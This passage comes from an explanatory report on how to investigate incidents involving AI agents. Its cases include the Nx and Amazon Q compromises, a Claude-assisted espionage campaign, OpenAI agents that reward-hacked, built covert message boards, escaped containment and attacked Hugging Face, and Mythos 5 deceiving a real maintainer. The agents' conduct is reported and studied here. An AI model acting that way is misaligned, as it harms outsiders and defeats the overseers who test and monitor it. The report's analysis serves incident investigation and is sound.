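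The advisory identifies the faulty check as the root cause. Strumpflohner also cites two permissive settings that made the fault exploitable, and calls it a "critical mistake" that anybody who got into the code repository could publish to npm. Nx stopped using npm tokens for publishing and now requires a person to approve each release. Staff also have to approve any automated process that an outside contributor triggers. These changes protect Nx's releases but don't stop other malware from using a programmer's AI tools, which Nx does not control.

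### Amazon Q and the instruction that failed

In July 2025 an attacker put a malicious instruction into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add code to the product's public repository. AWS then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, but a syntax error prevented it from running. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

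This account revises one from 23 July, in which AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that no users were affected. Two days later, AWS acknowledged that customers had received the malicious code. The revised page has the new date but does not list what changed, so readers of the first version would have to compare the two.

AWS published a fingerprint of the affected file so that customers could check their own copies, but did not describe what the code was for. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) explains that the commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Readers need that information to judge how serious the incident would have been if the attacker had not made a syntax error. In Google's template, that error would belong under "where we got lucky".

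### Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers ran Claude Code themselves. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms and divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic's shorter web version estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. This is unusually good information about human approval, though the people giving approval were the attackers.

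The percentage is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work. It gives two examples of how the attackers divided their time. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in both was between about 86% and 99%, so the percentage probably covers other stages or measures something other than time.

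It also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software framework around Claude, which was the hardest part. Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. A report that gives a percentage for autonomy should state what the percentage measures and whether it includes the set-up.

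Anthropic reported roughly 30 targets and "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop nevertheless opened its article by saying Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations. Writers can make this mistake less likely by always giving the numbers of attempts and successes together.

Anthropic handled one correction well. In the web version of its report, it originally wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a dated note with both wordings.

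### The missing indicators of compromise

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that it therefore gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the techniques were standard and existing tools could already detect them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* said that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them.

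Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail about the agents, including prompts, code samples, failures and the number of times people had to intervene.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. In December 2025 Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, repeated that the company had shared them with partners. In his testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham asked for stronger channels between AI developers and the US government for sharing such indicators.

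The reply answers the charge that Anthropic kept the indicators to itself, but it doesn't help organisations outside those agreements. Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate", so a victim it had not identified would have had no way to check whether it had been attacked. Private sharing may have been justified, but Anthropic should at least have said in the report that indicators existed and how defenders could ask for them.

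Anthropic later published more about the group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counted 30 techniques the group had used and reported that its victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries. Many less dangerous attackers had used a similar number of techniques, so the researchers concluded that the group stood out for how it had automated them. The paper partly answers Easterly, but it still doesn't include the prompts or failures. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had a section headed "Indicators of compromise" in its case study of a Russian espionage group.

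### Who holds which part of the record

Three parties usually hold evidence about an attack through an agent. The model provider may have the model's inputs and outputs. The deploying company, which built or set up the agent, knows its permissions and what it connected to. The victim can see what happened to its own systems.

In the espionage campaign, the attackers were also the deployers. Their framework kept track of the attack and combined the results of many sessions, while Anthropic could see only how they used Claude. Anthropic's record was also an unreliable guide to what had succeeded, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Only the victims' systems could confirm that a login had succeeded. Anthropic writes that it "validated" the successful intrusions but doesn't explain how or say whether the victims helped.

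Anthropic also had evidence that no single victim could have assembled. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. These were minor clues, and Anthropic based its attribution on other evidence too, some of which it kept private.

In the Nx breach, each affected programmer was both deployer and victim, and the evidence was also spread across companies that had no part in running the agents. GitHub protected the victims by taking the repositories of stolen data offline, but some victims then had to ask GitHub's support staff for a copy and ask Nx how to decode it. Anyone removing stolen data from public view should first save a copy for its owner.

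The name on an account can mislead investigators as well. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Investigators using the provider's logs would first have traced the attacks to the company that owned the key, which was itself a victim. A provider should therefore describe the account holder and whoever used the account separately until it has evidence that they are the same.

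### What each party should supply

The parties can match their records more easily if they exchange request identifiers, file fingerprints and network addresses. Each should write "not held" where it lacks a record, because a blank could also mean that nobody looked. The table lists what each party should contribute on the five questions, the harm and the indicators.

| Field | Model provider | Deploying company | Victim |
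|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Account, key and network address behind the requests, with first and last times | Page, email, issue or file that carried the instruction, and who could write to it | First contact from the attacker or its software |
| Text the agent read | Model's full input, if stored | Original planted text and what the harness passed to the model | Any prompts in malware or other files the attacker left |
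| Authority | Model version, active safeguards and tools offered to the model | Permissions, credentials and systems shared with other processes | Accounts the attacker used and what they could reach |
| Actions | Tool calls the model requested, and any refusals | Calls the harness carried out, with their results | Independent logs showing which actions succeeded |
| Human approval | Messages in which an operator approved a step | Approval settings, what the person saw and what they accepted | Whether anyone had authorised the access or a security test |
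| Harm | Number of targets, and of successes that victims confirmed | Its own losses and the customers affected | Data taken or changed, and when the access ended |
| Indicators | Addresses, accounts and tool traces, or how defenders can request them | Fingerprints of malicious files and affected versions | Addresses, files and account changes found on its systems |

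## Finding the causes

A timeline can show that an agent found a password at 14:02 and used it at 14:03, but not why the password was there or why the agent used it. Investigators have several established methods for answering these questions, most of them older than AI agents, but each tends to miss something.

To compare them, suppose the traveller gives the travel agent a limit of €100 for the flight to Lisbon, and every seat costs more. The agent finds another customer's password saved in its browser, logs in as her and spends her travel voucher to bring the fare under the limit.

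### Four methods on one example

The simplest method is the five whys, which Toyota made famous. Investigators ask why the problem happened, then ask why again about each answer:

1. Why did the agent spend another customer's voucher? It could log in to her account.
2. Why could it log in? Her password was still saved in the browser.
3. Why was it still there? The company reuses browsers between runs to save time.
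4. Why does the company allow that? An engineer assumed that agents would open only their own customer's account.
5. Why did nobody question the assumption? Nobody reviews the set-up when the company switches to a new model.

This line of questioning ends in something the company can fix. But a colleague could instead answer the first question by saying that the agent was determined to meet the price limit. Asking why it was determined leads to how the developer trained the model, and the browser never comes up. The method produces a single chain of causes, and where it ends depends largely on the first answer.

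Teams also tend to stop at the first convenient cause, often one they can fix quickly. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI's staff found how agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory, closed that route and restarted the tests. Within hours, agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

A fault tree can hold several chains at once. Engineers at Bell Labs developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The harm goes at the top, and the events that could produce it go underneath, joined by "and" or "or". For the voucher, three things all have to happen:

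- the agent looks for a way round the price limit;
- it comes across a working password, either in the browser or in a file from an earlier run;
- the airline's site accepts the login.

With a probability for each event, the tree also gives a probability for the harm. Say the agent looks for a way round the limit in 5% of runs, the browser exposes a password in 4%, an old file exposes one in 1%, and the site accepts 80% of such logins. (All these figures are invented.) The probability is then

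0.05 × [1 − (1 − 0.04)(1 − 0.01)] × 0.8 ≈ 0.002,

or about one run in 500.

The multiplication is valid only if the events are independent, and with an agent they often aren't. An agent trying to get round the limit will search for a way to do it, and if searching raises its chance of finding a password to 50%, the probability of harm rises to 2%. A fault tree that treats the agent like a part that fails at random can therefore make a breach look much rarer than it is.

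Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which Simon Mylius used language models to suggest causes for fault trees, based on reports of AI incidents. This could help a team think of branches it had missed. But a model working from a published report is unlikely to recover a cause that the company left out.

Layered-defence models start from the protections instead. The best-known version, by the psychologist James Reason, compares each protection to a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The travel company might have a fresh browser for each run, an instruction to use only the customer's own account, a login code sent to the account holder's phone and a person who approves payments. Investigators ask why each one failed or was missing.

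The picture encourages people to think of holes lining up by bad luck. Four independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through one in 10,000, but a group of agents that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The chance is higher if the agents tell each other where the holes are. Layers may also depend on the same component. At OpenAI, Artifactory supplied the agents' software and was also part of what kept them off the internet, so breaking into it weakened more than one protection.

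Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (causal analysis based on systems theory) for accidents in which every part may have worked as designed. Investigators state the rule that should have prevented the harm and draw a diagram of everyone and everything responsible for enforcing it. For each, they ask what it was supposed to control, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable. They then look for flaws in the whole system, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody noticed.

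In the voucher case, the rule is that an agent may use only its own customer's accounts. An investigator using CAST might find that the harness team thought the browser team deleted passwords, while the browser team thought agents never saved any. The product manager saw only the share of successful bookings, which had been rising. The two teams' misunderstanding would have been harder to find with any of the other methods.

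CAST takes the most work, and outsiders can rarely do it properly because it depends on interviews and internal records. It can also produce a long list of flaws without showing which mattered most, and spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels obliged to act.

Hindsight bias affects all four methods. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical conflict had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't know. Investigators always know how the incident ended, so a report should state both what each person knew at the time and how often similar signs had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI, for example, doesn't say how many network-scan alerts its hacking tests normally set off. Readers would need that number to judge the decision in June to let the test continue.

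### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework specifically for AI agents. It draws on methods for studying human error, including one from aviation that traces an accident back from the pilot's mistake, through working conditions and supervision, to the organisation. They divide the causes of incidents into three categories.

System factors stay the same from task to task and include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to the situation and can include an unclear task, a tool with too much access or a web page with false information.

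Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled all this, and they are the causes closest to the incident. The framework has four kinds. The travel agent might have overlooked the name on the account (observation). It might have seen the name and assumed it belonged to the traveller's partner (understanding). It might have recognised that the account was a stranger's and used it anyway (decision-making). Or it might have meant only to look at the fares and redeemed the voucher by clicking the wrong button (action). A clearer display could fix the observation error but would do little about an agent that knew whose account it was.

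These labels describe flaws in behaviour, and the researchers don't assume that agents think as people do. Outsiders can't always tell which label applies. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot demonstration, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the assistant mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

Some causes fit more than one category. For example, a badly chosen reward is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task. The researchers advise recording a cause under whichever category best helps people find a fix.

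The framework has no category for staff decisions, although the aviation method it draws on has one. This is a serious gap for a breach report, because an investigator could fill in all three categories without mentioning that someone saw a warning and let the test continue. The table applies the framework to the OpenAI incident and adds the missing category.

| Category | Factors in the OpenAI incident |
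|---|---|
| System | Training for persistence; rewards for probing the environment and for improvised communication; hacking filters switched off |
| Contextual | Tasks that may have been impossible; long budgets; a shared, exploitable service; messages from other agents |
| Cognitive | A false belief about how the test was scored; a decision to continue outside the task's limits |
| Organisational (added) | Warnings that did not reach the people deciding whether to continue |

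### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

A credential shared by many agents contributed to the June takeover, but removing it did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Agents used the credential to build their first message board in May, without exploiting any flaw, and to obtain administrator rights in June. OpenAI in effect tested this cause by accident when it removed the credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July. On 8 July, agents built another board by writing messages in directory names.

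The deeper problem was that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another but connected them to the same service, Artifactory. According to METR, agents could post on the new board with only the permissions they needed to install software, and Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Undiscovered flaws in the service then gave the agents a route to the internet. A report that listed only those flaws would suggest that a software update was enough to fix the problem.

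The cause is also better stated as OpenAI's decision to remove safeguards without containment strong enough to replace them than as "the safeguards were off." OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking because it wanted to measure hacking ability, and the exercise could hardly have worked with them on. It also used simpler instructions than in its commercial products. It could have made those instructions stricter and still measured hacking ability, and in its preliminary tests, agents with the commercial instructions and harness attacked infrastructure far less often.

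The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's search of past training runs. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a local social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time and received the reward. OpenAI writes that faults in its systems and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

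The explanation is plausible because rewards of this kind make similar behaviour more likely. The increase in probing that OpenAI measured during training is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could also have probed more as it became more capable. Comparing it with a similar model trained without the faulty tasks would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a comparison.

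OpenAI has a similar explanation for the message boards. It trains models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to unofficial channels. Agents in training left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves, and other agents found the notes and realised they were not the only ones using those systems. In rare cases, training rewarded the communication that followed. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious kind on an enlarged scale, so it may still have been uncommon at the end of the run.

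The research model had also trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available, so its agents may have been recreating something familiar when they built a new board in July. More than two weeks before OpenAI published its findings, Willison (2026) suspected that training was the key to what went wrong.

The group seems to have strongly influenced agents once they were on the board. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active there before and during the start of the attack quickly joined in. However, METR's transcripts covered only agents that had used the board, so they can't show how much the board raised the chance of an attack. Most agents also didn't give the group as their reason for joining. In METR's rough classification of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 25 had an assignment from another agent or a share of divided work, and 21 wanted to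 help their peers.

*What Happened*, a blog post about the incident, quotes an agent that acknowledged it was going outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Under the framework, this is a failure of decision-making. The agent understood the limit, so stating it more clearly might not have changed its decision.

### A false belief about the scorer

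METR found another cause that OpenAI's explanation leaves out. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, called a flag. Within hours of creating the main board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.

The agents did not simply submit the flags they had calculated, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They had read in their instructions that other methods would fail, and they had read about such a check in the benchmark's paper. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included the check, so the agents could have passed with a calculated flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out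 of that effort.

METR classified 97 of the 100 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's description of the agents as looking for solutions online is therefore partly right. The difference matters for the fix, because hiding the answers better would not have deterred an agent that already had the answer and was trying to find out how the scorer would treat it.

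Accurate instructions might have prevented the breach, because agents that submitted a flag would have finished and stopped. But those agents would also have cheated successfully, and OpenAI would have recorded false scores for hacking ability. Investigators can report that the false belief probably prolonged the agents' search, though nobody has tested what the agents would have done without it.

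### The tasks nobody solved

OpenAI's best numerical evidence concerns task difficulty. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had answered correctly despite many attempts. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

To compare the two groups, divide each group's share of the discussion by its number of tasks:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

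So an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks agents discussed, but the ratio doesn't depend on the total. If it was 100, agents discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved ones (1%). Because OpenAI rounded the share of discussed tasks that were unsolved to 93%, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

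The transcripts provide a likely explanation for this strong association. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for help in its first message. The earliest board began similarly in May, when an agent in training needed a file it had no way to get.

Even so, the ratio doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack. It measures which tasks agents discussed, and an agent with a solvable task had less reason to mention it. It also doesn't separate a task's difficulty from the time an agent spent on it, because an agent stops once it solves its task but may continue for days if it can't. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they could work. If time was the main factor, shorter runs would have helped even with the same tasks.

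Most agents with unsolved tasks probably never joined the board. METR writes that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one. Even if all of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board were among those 4,400, only 27% of them took part. An impossible task may have made the behaviour much more likely, but it was not enough to cause it.

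A better model may solve some of the 198 tasks that OpenAI counts as unsolved. However, *ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark's paper, acknowledges that some of the weaknesses may not be exploitable and that some tasks have no known solution. With a two-hour limit, the best agents in the paper solved 157 tasks, and all the experiments together solved 239. If the paper covered the same 898 tasks, 659 were unsolved then, and later attempts have passed at least 461 of those.

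According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or about 269 to 359, are impossible by the intended method. If they are right, models were credited with solving at least 71 impossible tasks, and perhaps more than 160. The missing check may explain this, since a scorer that checked only the flag would accept one obtained by any route. The estimate could also be too high. Experts could find out by examining a sample of the 700 solved tasks and how the models passed them.

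The disagreement changes the size of the association but doesn't remove it. If 40% of tasks were impossible and all 198 unsolved tasks were among them, an impossible task was still at least 20 times as likely to come up on the board. A careful report would give both figures and call the 198 tasks "unsolved".

### A "rare and unexpected confluence"?

OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The causes it lists are impossible tasks in the test, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goal.

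The phrase is partly justified. In the earlier episodes in May and June, agents did not take over another company's servers. The main model was a research prototype that few people at OpenAI used, and it ran with long budgets and fewer safeguards than a commercial product. OpenAI also found much of the evidence about training after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Critics who treat the rise in probing as an obvious warning may have hindsight bias, since nobody has said that staff saw those measurements before the attack.

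But "rare" is hard to reconcile with the rest of OpenAI's findings. Unsolved tasks made up more than a fifth of the test, and two of the three "events" are better described as lasting properties of the models. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the company describing its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative".

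The three were not independent either. An unsolvable task kept a persistent agent running, a long run gave it time to find the board, and the board supplied other agents with the same problem. Multiplying three small probabilities would therefore give the wrong answer, as it did for the travel agent. Agents also repeatedly made unofficial boards, in different places and in separate runs. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had shown a general tendency to do this since at least May.

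Whether an agent's behaviour was unexpected depends on what people already knew. Some staff had seen the board and the forbidden internet access before the July tests, so by then the behaviour was unexpected mainly to people who had not been told. There were also public signs. The day after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach, Fortune (2026) reported that METR had been unable to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities confidently because the model tried to cheat so often. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* judged that the hacking skill involved was no greater than GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were already known to have. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, called the episode a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways.

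None of them had predicted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face. An investigator can reasonably call the attack surprising but the general behaviour foreseeable. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, which makes the behaviour look less like an outlier. But Anthropic's cases had a different cause, which was that its models had been told they were offline. Those cases therefore don't show that OpenAI's combination of conditions is common.

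The list of three also omits reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The technical report covers it at length a few paragraphs later, and OpenAI includes it among four patterns of misalignment in a post published the same day. From the list alone, a reader could think that well-behaved models had met unusual circumstances. A more accurate summary would be: "We trained persistent models that sometimes earned rewards by getting around restrictions. We then gave them long runs, many tasks they could not solve, and a shared service that let them communicate and reach the internet."

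### Why the warnings went no further

That summary still leaves out the response. OpenAI says agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising this behaviour takes several specialist teams. This is believable, but it doesn't explain why responders who had linked the network scan to the message board in June did not tell the leaders who later let testing resume.

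CAST is the most useful method here because investigators using it examine what each person thought they were controlling. The leaders believed a server had been compromised, so replacing it looked sufficient. To understand why they believed this, an investigator would have to ask who received the June findings, whether any procedure required a report to the alignment team, and who had the authority to stop a test. OpenAI plans to define all of this, which suggests it was unclear before, but the company does not describe the old arrangements. It says a separate review of how it responds to alignment incidents is continuing.

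Outsiders have offered other explanations. Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test and should have reassessed each time an agent acquired a new capability. *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* blames the volume of output, which its author thinks OpenAI's staff could not or would not slow down to read. Both explanations are worth investigating, but they come from people who had no access to the staff or their records, so a report should treat them as questions for interviews.

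OpenAI's monitoring also had a gap, because its automated checks of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since installed would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to act on that alert, and in June someone received an alert and let the test continue.

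### A rule for writing causes

Causes are easier to check, and harder to use as excuses, if the report separates three things: what let the agent act, what led it to act, and what delayed the response. For the travel agent, the section might read:

- "The agent could log in because we reused browsers that contained other customers' passwords."
- "It probably did so because no seat met the price limit and its training had rewarded completed bookings."
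- "We took nine days to notice because we monitored failed bookings but not logins."

Each sentence leads to a different repair, usually by a different team. If the company only fixes the browser, it still has an agent that looks for ways round its limits, and if it only retrains the agent, the passwords are still available to the next agent.

Each cause also needs supporting evidence and a stated level of confidence. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification of AI failures that labels each cause "known" or "potential". It helps to label two claims separately: that the condition existed, and that the incident would have been less likely or less harmful without it. For instance, OpenAI can prove that it switched off its filters, but it can only estimate what the agents would have done with other safeguards.

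The table applies the rule to the OpenAI incident.

| Part of the explanation | Cause | Did the condition exist? | Did it make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agents act | A shared service that every agent could write to and that had exploitable flaws | Known | Known; it was their main route to each other and the internet |
| Let the agents act | Safeguards switched off without strong enough containment | Known | Probable; OpenAI's tests are preliminary |
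| Led them to act | Unsolved tasks and long runs | Known, though the number of impossible tasks is disputed | Probable; the separate effects are unclear |
| Led them to act | A false belief that the scorer would read transcripts | Known for many agents, from METR's reading | Probable; nobody has tested it |
| Led them to act | Training that sometimes rewarded probing and unofficial communication | Known, from OpenAI's own review | Potential; there is no comparison model |
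| Led them to act | Messages from other agents | Known | Probable; there is no comparison group |
| Delayed the response | Staff who saw the warnings did not stop the tests or inform the leaders | Known; the reasons are not | Probable; stopping in June would have interrupted the activity |
| Delayed the response | Little monitoring of reasoning in research runs | Known | Potential; it depends on whether staff would have acted |

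The messages could also go in the first group, because they gave agents stolen credentials as well as a reason to join. In such cases the report should describe each effect in its own sentence. Training agents to distrust strangers' requests might weaken the messages' influence, but it would not stop an agent already looking for a password from using one it found on the board.

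## Testing an explanation by re-running the agent

OpenAI can show that many of its agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, but not that they would have behaved better without that belief. The most direct test is a replay, in which investigators put the same model back in the same situation, change one condition and count how often it repeats the behavior.

Investigators can re-run an AI agent from the same saved point as many times as their budget allows. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay the same from run to run, and each new run has only the information that investigators give it. A human intruder can't be tested this way, because they would remember the first attempt and how it ended.

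Suppose the travel agent has just learned that every seat costs more than €100. Investigators replay that moment 50 times unchanged, and the agent logs in to another customer's account in 20 of the replays. They then add a sentence to the instructions saying that the agent may come back without a booking, and it logs in to the account in only two of 50 more replays. (These figures are invented.) The report can then list the missing sentence as a contributing factor and state the size of its effect. Clearing the passwords out of the browser would instead test whether the agent would find another way round the price limit.

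### What happened at AISI

The fullest published example comes from AISI, which was comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises) in July 2026. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff traced the data to the run that attacked the GitHub project.

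AISI then reviewed all the runs and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The other five models averaged fewer than nine runs each, which is too few to rule out misbehavior in any of them. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time.

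XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted routes and failed. It concluded that its target downloaded software from GitHub. It then searched for related projects and chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. After it submitted the malicious code, another developer examined it and posted a warning. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to add the code again.

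AISI's first report, published on 4 August with a technical report numbered INC-2026-07-28-01, listed four causes:

- The agent pursued its goal persistently.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible without breaking the rules.
- Internet access was open, and no monitoring watched the test as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agent to avoid using the open internet against people, or to avoid deceiving them.

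In some runs, the instructions mistakenly put a network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with this mistake. That suggests the mistake had an effect, but AISI also saw out-of-scope actions in runs with correct instructions.

AISI was also unsure whether the agent knew its targets were real, and the right fix depends on the answer. If the agent attacked only because it mistook a person for part of the exercise, giving it better information should prevent similar attacks.

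### Telling the agent that the person was real

AISI (2026) published its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October. A longer paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments. A model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so in long runs the harness periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue from there.

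The original summary called the maintainer a "persona", so the investigators first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some weakened the supposed link between the maintainer and the exercise, while others stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets or that an attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays with each even number of clarifications from zero to 16, for a total of 225 per model. Another AI model wrote plausible results for the agent's tool calls, using details from the original run, so none of the replays used the internet.

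The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. At 95% confidence, this result is consistent with any true rate above about 89%.

The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The false belief can't be the whole explanation, because the attack continued even when the summary held enough information for the model to answer correctly.

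They then added instructions to the summary for the model not to attack the maintainers and to undo anything it had already done to them. The attack continued in 3 of 25 replays. The true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 to 3 is far too large to be chance. This supports the last cause on AISI's August list, the missing instruction. The summary had already described the maintainers as out of scope, so the drop apparently came from the explicit instructions.

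An operator can't rely on this result to write instructions for the next test, because the order named particular people whom nobody could have listed in advance. A general rule against acting on anyone outside the exercise would be more practical, but these replays did not include one.

"Continued the attack" covers preparing an attack as well as attempting one. Models that did not continue usually left their earlier actions in place, so a replay could count as clean while a harmful message stayed online.

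### Did the agent reason badly or look for excuses?

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered that the person was part of the exercise. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for Claude as evidence that the target was planted, though many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 12% of answers, it cited the year, 2026, which was correct.

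Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they tested. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model seemed to reach whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

The count of bad arguments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a model needs more invalid arguments to defend a wrong answer than a right one. A second experiment, in which the researchers repeated their questions after every turn of the 25 replays with all the clarifications, is more persuasive. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool results and judged that they counted against a link to the exercise in 18 of the replays and supported a link in only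 one. Something other than new evidence was probably changing Mythos 5's answers.

Anthropic had found a similar pattern in one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic showed the tool results from that run one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the run, the model had recognised the results as real in only three of its actions, or 1%. In 72% it attributed them to the simulation, and in the rest it ignored the question. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

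This makes reasoning text less useful for monitoring as well as for investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of those incidents, because the invalid reasoning made the actions look justified. A report that cites a lack of alerts should specify whether the monitor evaluated the actions themselves or the model's account of them.

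### From one run to 100 scenarios

Replays from a single summary can explain only one run. To find out whether the behaviour was more general, the AISI researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning after hours of failed attempts, and counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
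|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

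The last column shows different reasons for the zeros. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the available memory and ended early.

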